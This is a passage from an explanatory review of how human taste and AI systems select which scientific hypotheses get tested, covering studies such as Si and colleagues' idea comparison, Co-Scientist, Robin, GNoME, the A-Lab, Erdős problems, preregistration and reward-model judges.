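Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas. Scores for AI ideas fell further on all four measures, by more than chance would readily explain. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues find significant differences when they count each of the 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

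Reviewers' scores for the proposals predicted very little about the scores for the finished projects. Among AI ideas, the more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting projects. That correlation was −0.32, but it is based on 24 ideas, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.10. The correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be as high as 0.54, which would make reviewers' judgment quite useful. The effectiveness scores are also the closest thing in the study to an outcome, because reviewers based them on how well the method had performed against existing ones, while excitement is still a matter of taste after the results are in.

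Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores changed. Reviewers of the proposals could not know whether a method would work, and often judged it as if it would. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see disappointing results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

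Some AI proposals had also gained appeal by including expensive evaluations. One planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that no people had checked the answers. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas but for none of the human ones. The pattern of scores remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

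The comparison between people and AI has another weakness. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the agent's ideas came from extensive sampling, while each person contributed one idea. The agent's surviving ideas were therefore more exposed to the winner's curse.

All the ideas concerned prompting and had to fit into three months, so the results may not apply to larger projects or other sciences. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may write proposals that do better when tested. Of the 66 people who began, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. Those who finished human ideas spent about 19 hours longer on average than those who finished AI ideas. The finding about reviewers is less dated than the finding about AI, because it concerns how well people can judge a proposal by reading it.

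### Guessing which method will win

Reviewers might do better with a narrower question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts descriptions of two methods from a published paper, without the results, and asked which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The experts were 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair.

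The majority vote of five experts was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. The team also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, and it was right for 29, or 64.4%. Using only the best expert on each topic would have given 60%, but the team identified those experts from their answers to the same questions, so 60% overstates how well they would do on new ones.

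Wen and colleagues chose these 45 pairs as a challenging subset of the full 1,585. The trained system scored 64.4% on them and 77% on the full set, and experts would probably also do better on ordinary pairs. Because there were only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy on hard pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 63%.

The trained system's success suggests that the results are partly predictable, so unpredictability may not fully excuse the experts' errors. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found the same in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a larger collection of 11,488 pairs. A small model that they trained on past results picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training. They left out near ties, which makes the task easier, and did not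 test human experts. Still, a model trained on many past results can evidently use descriptions of methods to help predict which will perform better.

Predictions about new work are harder to assess. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 comparisons from the then-unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' study. It got 21 right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

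Experts may be better at knowing when to trust their predictions than at making them. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences. Experts were right only about 20% of the time, and AI models 14% to 26%. The experts also rated how feasible each prediction was, and they correctly answered about 80% of the questions they considered most feasible and 5% of those they considered least feasible. Because their overall accuracy was about 20%, the most feasible questions can have made up no more than about a quarter of the total. A laboratory could therefore give predictions considerable weight when the experts are confident and choose hypotheses in some other way when they are unsure.

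AI agents can now run enough small experiments to test every candidate on a list. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read recent papers, propose 415 small experiments and rank them. Other agents then attempted all of the experiments. A panel of AI auditors rated an agent's first choice the most valuable 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written first worked about as well. The agents also favoured safe experiments. Of their first choices, 47% met the threshold the agent had set in advance, compared with 29% of their last choices. No people ranked the experiments, so the study cannot show whether human researchers would have chosen better.

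### Five targets for liver scarring

The search for liver drugs mentioned at the start allows a direct comparison between a scientist's choices and a machine's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes might contribute to liver scarring. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes to DNA, or to the proteins that package it, that affect which genes are active. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three targets: a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases (HDACs), and the proteins BRD4 and DNMT1.

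For comparison, Gary Peltz, a team member, chose two other targets from the literature. He picked EZH2 because blocking it had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment, and SMARCA2/4 because it interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells that develop scar tissue when exposed to a growth factor.

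The HDAC drug and all three drugs against BRD4 reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. The organoids responded to three kinds of drug that the team already knew to work, so the test could detect a success.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets therefore worked and neither of the scientist's two did, which is very little evidence about how well either picks targets. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, and each was equally likely to be one of them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Counting the three BRD4 drugs as separate successes would add little evidence, because they act on the same protein.

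The comparison was also uneven. Peltz chose "other" targets, so he could not choose the ones that Co-Scientist had already named. If HDACs had been at the top of his own list, the success would still have been credited to Co-Scientist. The team tried only one drug against each of his targets, and a different drug might have worked. We can also learn almost nothing about scientists in general from one scientist's two choices.

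Published success in mice is one of the best reasons a scientist can have for choosing a target. EZH2 had that support and still failed in human cells. If this happened often, it would be a reason to trust mouse results less, but one case cannot show how often it happens. Success in organoids may not carry over to patients either.

### Noise or bias

The table presents the five main comparisons in the same format. For Si and colleagues' study, the AI ideas count as the preferred candidates because reviewers had rated them higher as proposals.

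| Study | Preferred candidates | Result | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | popular amines | 63% gave a crystal | less popular amines | 75% |
| Lyu and colleagues | molecules picked by eye | 24% bound | molecules picked by score | 24% |
| Si and colleagues | AI ideas | effectiveness 4.13 | human ideas | 4.78 |
| Wen and colleagues | method the experts favoured | won 22 of 45 | the other method | won 23 of 45 |
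| Guan and colleagues | scientist's targets | 0 of 2 worked | Co-Scientist's targets | 2 of 3 |

Chance could account for every difference in the table, but these studies were too small to detect a modest advantage for the preferred candidates. If preferred candidates succeeded 60% of the time and others 50%, a study would need to test nearly 400 of each to detect the difference reliably. In the earlier model of a laboratory, the assumed correlation of 0.3 between appeal and value would let a judge pick the better of two random candidates about 60% of the time. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study could have had that much skill and still scored 48.9% on 45 pairs.

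Even where people predict badly, the cause may be noise in their ratings. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed ratings of 98 proposals from the earlier study that supplied Si and colleagues with their ideas. Most proposals had only two ratings. When the reanalysis split each proposal's ratings into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at just 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility, which makes them too unreliable to predict anything well.

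Noise in the ratings could hide a real relationship between the novelty of proposals and the novelty of finished projects. Averaging all the ratings of a proposal raises the reliability of its novelty score to about 0.42. Suppose that each finished project has four reviews, and that any two reviewers agree about as well as conference reviewers do, with a correlation of 0.34. Even if proposals and finished projects ranked in exactly the same order of novelty, the measured correlation would then be only roughly 0.53. If the true relationship were half as strong, the measured correlation would be about 0.26, and 24 ideas are too few to distinguish that from zero. The near-zero correlations for novelty are therefore evidence against perfect foresight, but they are consistent with some foresight.

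If experts' errors come from a shared bias rather than noise, they should tend to make the same mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' study, individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to form it. The experts therefore shared only a modest preference for one method over the other, and it had no visible relation to which method won.

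Wen and colleagues report one possible bias. Experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex of two methods was the worse one. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who treats complexity as a good sign will do badly on pairs chosen so that the complex method loses. The experts would be biased if they relied on complexity more than is justified by how often the more complex method wins. Testing that would also require their results on pairs where the complex method won.

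Si and colleagues' study has better evidence of a shared error. Reviewers who read the proposals expected AI ideas to be more effective than human ones by nearly 1.2 points, but the finished projects showed no such advantage. A funder who relied on the proposal scores would have given too much money to AI ideas. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have helped, because the error was in the average score. Training reviewers to ask what would remain of a proposal if its method failed might have helped.

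The bias is easiest to see in the choice of amines. Chemists kept returning to the same 70 of the 415 amines, whereas bad guesses by individual chemists would have been scattered across all of them. This preference meant that some materials were never tried. A chemist looking back over a year of good crystals would have noticed nothing wrong, because the preference did not lower the success rate by much, if at all.

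Human judgment was most useful when people could see something directly relevant to the result, such as the strain in a docked molecule, or could tell that the result was predictable. It was least useful when they had to assume what the experiment was meant to test, such as whether a new prompting method works. Jia and colleagues suggest using chemists' knowledge only to rule out impossible, unsafe or overly expensive experiments, then choosing at random from the rest.

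## Who chose the tests in deployed AI-for-science systems

For most of the best-known AI systems for science, a language model or a screening program cut a large pool of candidates down to a short list, and people picked a few from that list to test. None of the developers chose their tests at random. Some published enough to reconstruct each step, while others left out the size of the pool.

### Thirty leukaemia drugs, five tests

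Google's Co-Scientist, which suggested the liver targets discussed earlier, is a set of AI agents that run on the company's Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system narrows its own output. After a scientist writes a research goal, one agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, another reviews them and discards those that look flawed or already known, and a third ranks the rest in a tournament.

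In each match, the ranking agent compares two hypotheses and declares a winner. For hypotheses near the top, it first simulates a scientific debate over several turns. Those lower down get a single quick comparison. The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

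and after the match A's rating changes by K × (result − expected chance), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the winner of a match between two newcomers rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat a newcomer 76% of the time, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

These ratings are based only on the model's comparisons, not on experiments. The system gives priority in later matches to new and high-ranking hypotheses, and another agent builds new hypotheses mainly by refining the leaders. A good idea that loses its first quick comparison may therefore get little further attention and lead to few new hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues built in some protection against this. Refined versions never replace the originals, and one of the system's strategies is to generate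 hypotheses that deliberately depart from existing ones.

Across 203 research goals, the ranking agent's ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. It is less clear whether scientists also preferred the later hypotheses. For 11 of the goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random order would give 2.5, and with 11 goals the gap could easily be chance. Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are needed.

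For drug repurposing, the team restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. It then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and showed oncologists the 30 top-ranked candidates. The article does not report how many leukaemia candidates the system had ranked. The oncologists chose five, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways and drugs with laboratory evidence of relevance to this leukaemia. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The article reports no tests of the other 25.

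The oncologists' criteria probably raised the odds of success, but they also favoured candidates that were already well known. Binimetinib had already been tested in a clinical trial of patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned, and it had limited effect. Co-Scientist's proposal to give it to newly diagnosed patients instead was new, but a test on cells in a dish provides little evidence for or against it.

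In a second round, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Gottweis and colleagues describe this as a test without oversight, although experts still reviewed the list and selected the top three. One of the three, KIRA6, worked, compared with three of five drugs in the first round. We would expect a lower success rate when candidates have less evidence behind them, but eight drugs are far too few to show this effect.

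Even the one success depends on which cells are considered. KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-leukaemia control cells took 180. The team highlights this 18-fold gap as a possible margin of safety. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at a lower dose than those cancers. For the two failed drugs, the team reports weak effects in MOLM-13 cells, the line in which KIRA6 also did worst.

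The team also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In one cell line the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, and in another the results were mixed. The article does not report how many combinations the system proposed or how the team chose these seven.

In the liver study, people also chose which of the AI's hypotheses to test. Guan and colleagues present the three epigenetic targets as Co-Scientist's suggestions, but according to Gottweis and colleagues, experts had selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses. The study therefore compared the two targets Gary Peltz chose with a machine's list that scientists had already filtered.

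This filtering is quick. Gottweis and colleagues report that the final review for the leukaemia work took roughly three hours, which is about six minutes per candidate if it covered 30 candidates.

### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, let a model make more of the choice about what to test. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a system of the same name to look for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin first proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test, and a language model compared the proposals in all 45 possible pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear debris. This choice ruled out testing drugs against the other nine mechanisms, so it probably excluded more good candidates than any later step.

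Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, so each drug was in about 20 comparisons. It considered the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacological properties and the quality of the supporting literature. A little-studied drug is at a disadvantage on the literature criterion however well it works, much as little-studied genes are less likely to be mentioned in abstracts.

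Experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and another model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. If the team measured this on the same comparisons that shaped the instructions, agreement would be lower on new hypotheses. When shown a pair again, the judge chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This reduces noise, but it also means the judge applies any bias it learned from the experts more consistently.

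Ghareeb and colleagues tested the five top-ranked candidates. One of them, Y-27632, increased the uptake of debris. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing the same effect in similar cells from human donors, so the first hit was already a well-supported candidate. After a second round of proposals, the team tested ten more drugs and found that ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma treatment that acts on the same target, increased uptake even more. The preprint does not give the number of drugs proposed in the second round or explain why the team tested those ten.

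FutureHouse's accounts disagree about how many candidates the team tested in the first round. The preprint's narrative describes five, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports ten. The preprint's materials list fits the larger number, because it contains 21 substances, as ten candidates in each round would require when one first-round candidate was a pair of drugs. If the team did test ten, the preprint's narrative leaves out five of them, and a hit rate calculated from it would be too high.

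The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. A reader choosing which drug to follow up would respond very differently to these two numbers.

The results a team highlights can also change later. In a May 2026 update, when *Nature* published the work, FutureHouse drew attention to KL001, an experimental compound that works by an unfamiliar mechanism, affecting the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 was already in the table of concentrations in the 2025 materials list, but the preprint's account of the results does not mention it, and the headline featured the glaucoma drug. The team may have needed the year in between to confirm the mechanism.

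Rodriques and colleagues credit Robin with generating all the hypotheses and choosing all the experiments. This is broadly fair for the drugs in the first round, where people followed Robin's ranking. But people chose the disease and decided how many drugs to test. They also replaced the retinal material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, because beads were available. Ghareeb and colleagues also had Robin generate hypotheses for ten other diseases, but report no experiments on them.

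Kosmos, Robin's successor, comes from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. In *Kosmos*, the paper introducing the system, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from its reports and found that 79% were accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements about data analysis but only 58% for interpretations that combined several pieces of evidence. Scientists use these interpretations to decide which findings deserve an experiment.

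Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries that Kosmos made with academic collaborators. Three reproduced findings that the collaborators had reached but Kosmos had not seen, and four were new. They do not say how many findings the collaborators set aside. Edison Scientific said in its announcement that Kosmos often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and that its own staff often run the system several times on the same goal. Someone then has to decide which run to believe, so the seven discoveries cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

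### Three manuscripts from Sakana

The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, works on machine learning, where it can run its own experiments on a computer. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah) lists hypothesis generation, experiments and paper writing among the stages the system automates. People are left to decide which of its papers to show to others.

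In 2025 Sakana's researchers gave the system the broad topic of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and it produced complete manuscripts. The researchers read them and chose three to submit, judging them on quality and variety. The workshop's reviewers, who knew that some submissions might come from AI, scored one of the three high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew that paper, as agreed with the organisers. Sakana did not say in its announcement how many manuscripts the researchers had chosen from.

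The acceptance of one of the three papers reflects the work of both the system and its human editors. The editors would have discarded 7 papers if the system had written 10, or 97 if it had written 100. Sakana estimates that such workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, so even the selected papers did no better than typical ones, though three is a tiny sample. Its researchers also judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

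Here, unlike in the drug studies, the experiments came before the human selection, so the editors could see the results when they chose papers. This made choosing easier, but it also meant they could pick papers whose results came out well by luck. A reader who sees only the chosen papers cannot tell whether a good result reflects luck or the quality of the work.

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that this kind of selection will become scientists' main work. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that choosing what to study means allocating limited resources, which depends on people's values, and that a machine cannot be held responsible for a bad choice. This supports keeping people responsible, but that is hard to enforce if nobody records which ideas they turned down. Tan's group has built a website where scientists rate and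 comment on research ideas from people and AI. The ratings and comments would provide part of this record, though public ratings may also lead scientists to favour the same ideas.

### Predicted and synthesised crystals

Materials science has produced the largest pools of candidates. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes generating more than a billion candidates, screening them with a neural network and checking the promising ones with a slower physical calculation. The paper reports 2.2 million new structures the calculation found stable relative to previously known materials, and singles out about 381,000 as the most stable. In the later rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network selected passed the calculation, a hit rate that compares one computation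 with another.

Laboratories had made 736 of GNoME's predicted structures by publication. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare this number with the 2.2 million predictions to illustrate the gap between prediction and experiment. The ratio is 0.03%, but like the 80%, it is not a hit rate. The chemists who made the 736 were working independently of GNoME, and nobody had tried to make most of the others. The 736 are mainly evidence that some predictions match what chemists were already making.

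Bisht and colleagues also cite a review by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who asked whether GNoME's proposed crystals were new, possible to make and useful. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria. This is a serious criticism of the list as a guide to what to make next, because stability is only one part of a material's value. But Cheetham and Seshadri judged the crystals on paper, as the chemists in earlier sections judged fragments and amines, so their verdict is also a form of taste until somebody tests it.

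Szymanski and colleagues (2023) gave the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 58 target compounds to make. The researchers chose compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations and for which they could find no report of anyone making them. Over 17 days, robots mixed powders, heated them and analysed the products with X-rays. The original paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58, or 71%, and discussed why the other 17 failed.

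A program proposed the first recipes for each target by analogy with known materials. These recipes accounted for 35 of the 41 reported successes, and they worked more often when the target closely resembled a material that chemists had already made. The laboratory attempted all 58 targets, so familiarity did not affect which compounds were tested.

The A-Lab account is the most complete for any of these systems, and the dispute about it is over what counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues (2024), a group of chemists and materials scientists, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, many of them already known. The calculations had given each metal its own fixed position in the crystal, but in the real product two metals may share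 positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the automated analysis had accepted the predicted one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The 71% may still be a fair measure of how often the robots made something that fitted the expected pattern, but the rate of discovery could be as low as zero. A laboratory can publish every test it ran and still mislead readers if the program that identifies its products is set up to look for a new material.

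### Choosing problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a formal proof is correct. Bisht and colleagues, who doubt that current systems can do autonomous natural science, accept that autonomy is more achievable in mathematics for this reason. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Ada Fang, Kevin Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts mathematics with biomedicine, where each test gives scientists only part of the information they need. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how interesting the theorem is, but taste still affects which problems an AI system attempts and which of its results people read.

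The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran an agent on 700 that the site listed as open. An AI checker discarded most of the output, which left 212 answers for mathematicians to read. They could clearly grade 200 of these:

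| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the problem as Erdős meant it | 13 |

Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The answers to the other five appeared to be new, and those five make up 0.7% of the problems attempted.

The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, so people had to find the errors. A formal checker could have caught the 137 wrong answers, but it would have accepted the 50 that answered an unintended question, because it verifies only the statement it receives. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one worth proving. The same issue arose in January 2026, when users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing program, produced a machine-checked proof of Erdős problem 728. The problem's original wording was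 loose, so people first had to work out what Erdős had intended.

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. This is some of the most direct evidence that what remains unsolved depends on attention as well as difficulty, since mathematicians had passed over at least a few problems within reach. Such problems may be rare, as the agent found new answers to only five of the 700, though a stronger system would presumably find more.

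Feng and colleagues attempted a long list of problems and reported their failures, so their study is far better evidence about success rates than individual announcements are. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has kept a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, has warned that people are much more likely to report successes than failed attempts.

The list of problems behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts was much longer, but it too included only questions that somebody thought worth writing down. A mathematician who read one manuscript a day would need nearly two years to finish them, so most readers will start with a famous problem or a familiar field. Neglect does less damage here than in a drug search, because a correct proof that nobody reads this year will still be correct when somebody needs it, whereas an untested drug gives researchers nothing to build on.

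### From a few successes to a hit rate

The table shows how little we can infer about each pool from its reported successes. The last column gives the lowest and highest number of successes the whole pool could contain, given the reported results.

| System | Pool | Tested | Reported successes | Possible successes in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, first leukaemia round | 30 | 5 | 3 | 3 to 28 |
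| Robin, first round, as in the preprint | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 26 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | not published | 3 | 1 | unknown |
| GNoME | 2.2 million | unknown | 736 | 736 to 2.2 million |
| A-Lab, as first reported | 58 | 58 | 41 | 41 |

The highest and lowest values are unlikely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about how well people chose. Co-Scientist's three successes in five tests could come from a pool in which 60% of the drugs work and oncologists who choose no better than chance, or equally from a pool in which 20% work and oncologists who choose very well. The result alone doesn't show how much credit belongs to Co-Scientist and how much to the oncologists. Even if the oncologists had drawn the five drugs at random, the share of drugs in the pool that work could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

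The pools in the table had also been selected beforehand. The 30 leukaemia drugs were the top of a longer ranking, and the A-Lab's 58 targets had passed a screen for stability. A success rate for a short list doesn't measure how the candidates that a model had already discarded would have performed.

Publication adds further selection. Suppose 20 teams each test five candidates from pools in which 10% would work. About eight teams will find at least one success by chance, and those eight are the most likely to publish. Their average hit rate will be about 24%, more than twice the true rate, even though no team was dishonest or chose badly. Ada Fang and colleagues, surveying biomedical systems, describe the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

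The published criteria also leave out what researchers would learn if a hypothesis failed, which is part of the value of a test. Co-Scientist's default criteria are fit with the scientist's goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, and those for Robin's judge are a strong rationale and good supporting evidence. Most of these concern the chance of success or the novelty of the result.

### Registering hypotheses before the test

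Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems record their hypotheses in a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Medical researchers already have to register clinical trials in advance. In other fields, many scientists skip registration to avoid the paperwork, but an AI system could file each entry automatically, so someone would have to choose to leave one out.

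Registration would fill some of the gaps described above. A dated list would settle whether Robin's first round had five tests or ten. If the system had to register each project, the list would also show how many manuscripts Sakana chose from. If a team also had to name its main measure in advance, readers would know whether the KIRA6 experiment was meant to find a drug for one leukaemia cell line or for all four.

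Some evidence from medicine suggests that this changes what gets reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed, including the treatments comparison groups received, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

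But registering a test does not make anyone publish its result. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of more than 4,000 clinical trials required by US law to report results within a year of completion had done so on time. A person may run an experiment six months after an AI system files the hypothesis and never return to the entry. The repository would need a rule requiring outcomes as well as hypotheses, and someone to enforce it.

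Bisht and colleagues also want the repository to supply failures for training new models. They cite Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), whose model, trained partly on unpublished failed reactions, predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. This supports recording failures, but a repository can only record failures of tests that somebody ran. If chemists always work at the same acidity, a model trained on their failures will learn little about other acidities.

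The main limit of the proposal is that registration would not solve the selective-labels problem. If a laboratory registered 1,000 hypotheses and tested three, everyone would know that 997 went untested, but nobody would know how many of those would have worked. Only tests of candidates that nobody favoured, such as a random quota, can fill in the missing outcomes. Registration would make such a quota easier to run, because it would preserve the list to draw from and prevent the laboratory from quietly dropping the failures.

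If a system can register any number of hypotheses, it can list so many that one is bound to be right. For example, a system that lists all 100 possible targets for a disease will include the correct one. Requiring a probability for each hypothesis would prevent the system from getting credit for this, because giving every target a 1% chance favors none of them. Recording each candidate's rank and who rejected it would be even more useful, because researchers could then check whether familiar candidates keep getting tested ahead of unfamiliar ones with the same estimated value.

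A repository might also show that many entries are nearly identical. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of published papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They then estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ideas, and one from each of ten models to only 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. These estimates depend on how a program scored similarity of meaning, and giving every model the same paper may have made their hypotheses more alike. Still, a laboratory that could see others testing the same idea might spend its budget on a different one, which would recover some of the coverage lost when many laboratories share the same taste.

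Companies have good reason to resist, because publishing a drug candidate early can ruin a patent application and help competitors. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and compliance would be hard to secure. A repository could accept sealed entries whose dates are public but whose contents stay private for a few years. That would preserve the count of what a company had proposed and tested, but until the contents became public, other laboratories could not use them to avoid repeating the company's failures.

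## AI models as judges of what is worth testing

Nobody can read 100,000 hypotheses, so a model usually makes the first selection. Most AI judges learn from what people have rated highly, cited or published, so they largely copy human taste and add some biases of their own. Removing human taste from the choice would require a model that learned the value of a test from something other than people's opinions.

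### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is a model trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs they would prefer. Somebody reads hypotheses A and B and says which is better. The reward model gives each hypothesis a score, r_A and r_B, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the same curve as the Elo formula in Co-Scientist's tournaments, on a different scale. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

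Suppose the head of the kidney group prefers the familiar drug to the antifungal, but the model initially scores them 0.2 and 0.7. It therefore gives her choice a probability of only 38%, and the penalty for this error is −ln(0.38), or about 0.97. To reduce the penalty, the training program raises the familiar drug's score and lowers the antifungal's, each in proportion to the 62% shortfall. A full step would move the scores to 0.82 and 0.08. The model would then give her choice a probability of 68%, and the penalty would fall to 0.39.

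In practice, the program adjusts the model's internal weights instead of the two scores, so each comparison also changes the scores of similar candidates. The calculation doesn't take into account whether either drug works. After enough comparisons like this one, the model will give low scores to unfamiliar drugs she has never seen.

### Scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues trained a reward model in this way on ratings from their survey of preprint authors. They turned each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into at most four pairs, leaving out ties and any pair whose order followed from the others. When they included the redundant pairs, the model reached about 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new data. They also added a margin to the formula, which required a larger gap between the model's scores for two hypotheses when the scientist had rated one much higher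 than the other.

In biology, the trained judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. General-purpose reward models without this training scored 47% to 55% across all fields, which is about chance. Chatbots that rated one hypothesis at a time scored 30% to 55%, largely because they gave both hypotheses the same middling rating, which counted as wrong. When Bao and colleagues asked the same chatbots directly which hypothesis was better, they agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question. Untrained judges can therefore partly predict scientists' ratings, but not reliably.

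The trained judge also beat the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but the tasks are quite different. The judge predicted one scientist's ratings and had that scientist's own hypothesis in its instructions, while the 61% figure comes from comparing different people's scores for finished papers.

Giving the judge the scientist's own hypothesis may also lead it to reproduce the scientist's bias. Because scientists favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, a judge can do well just by measuring resemblance. A laboratory that gave such a judge its favourite hypothesis would get back a list of similar ones. Replacing that hypothesis with another scientist's and measuring how much the ranking changed would show how much the judge relies on resemblance.

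The judge gives separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. If a laboratory used the weights that best fitted scientists' willingness to pursue hypotheses in the survey, the combined score would reproduce the scientists' preference for safe hypotheses.

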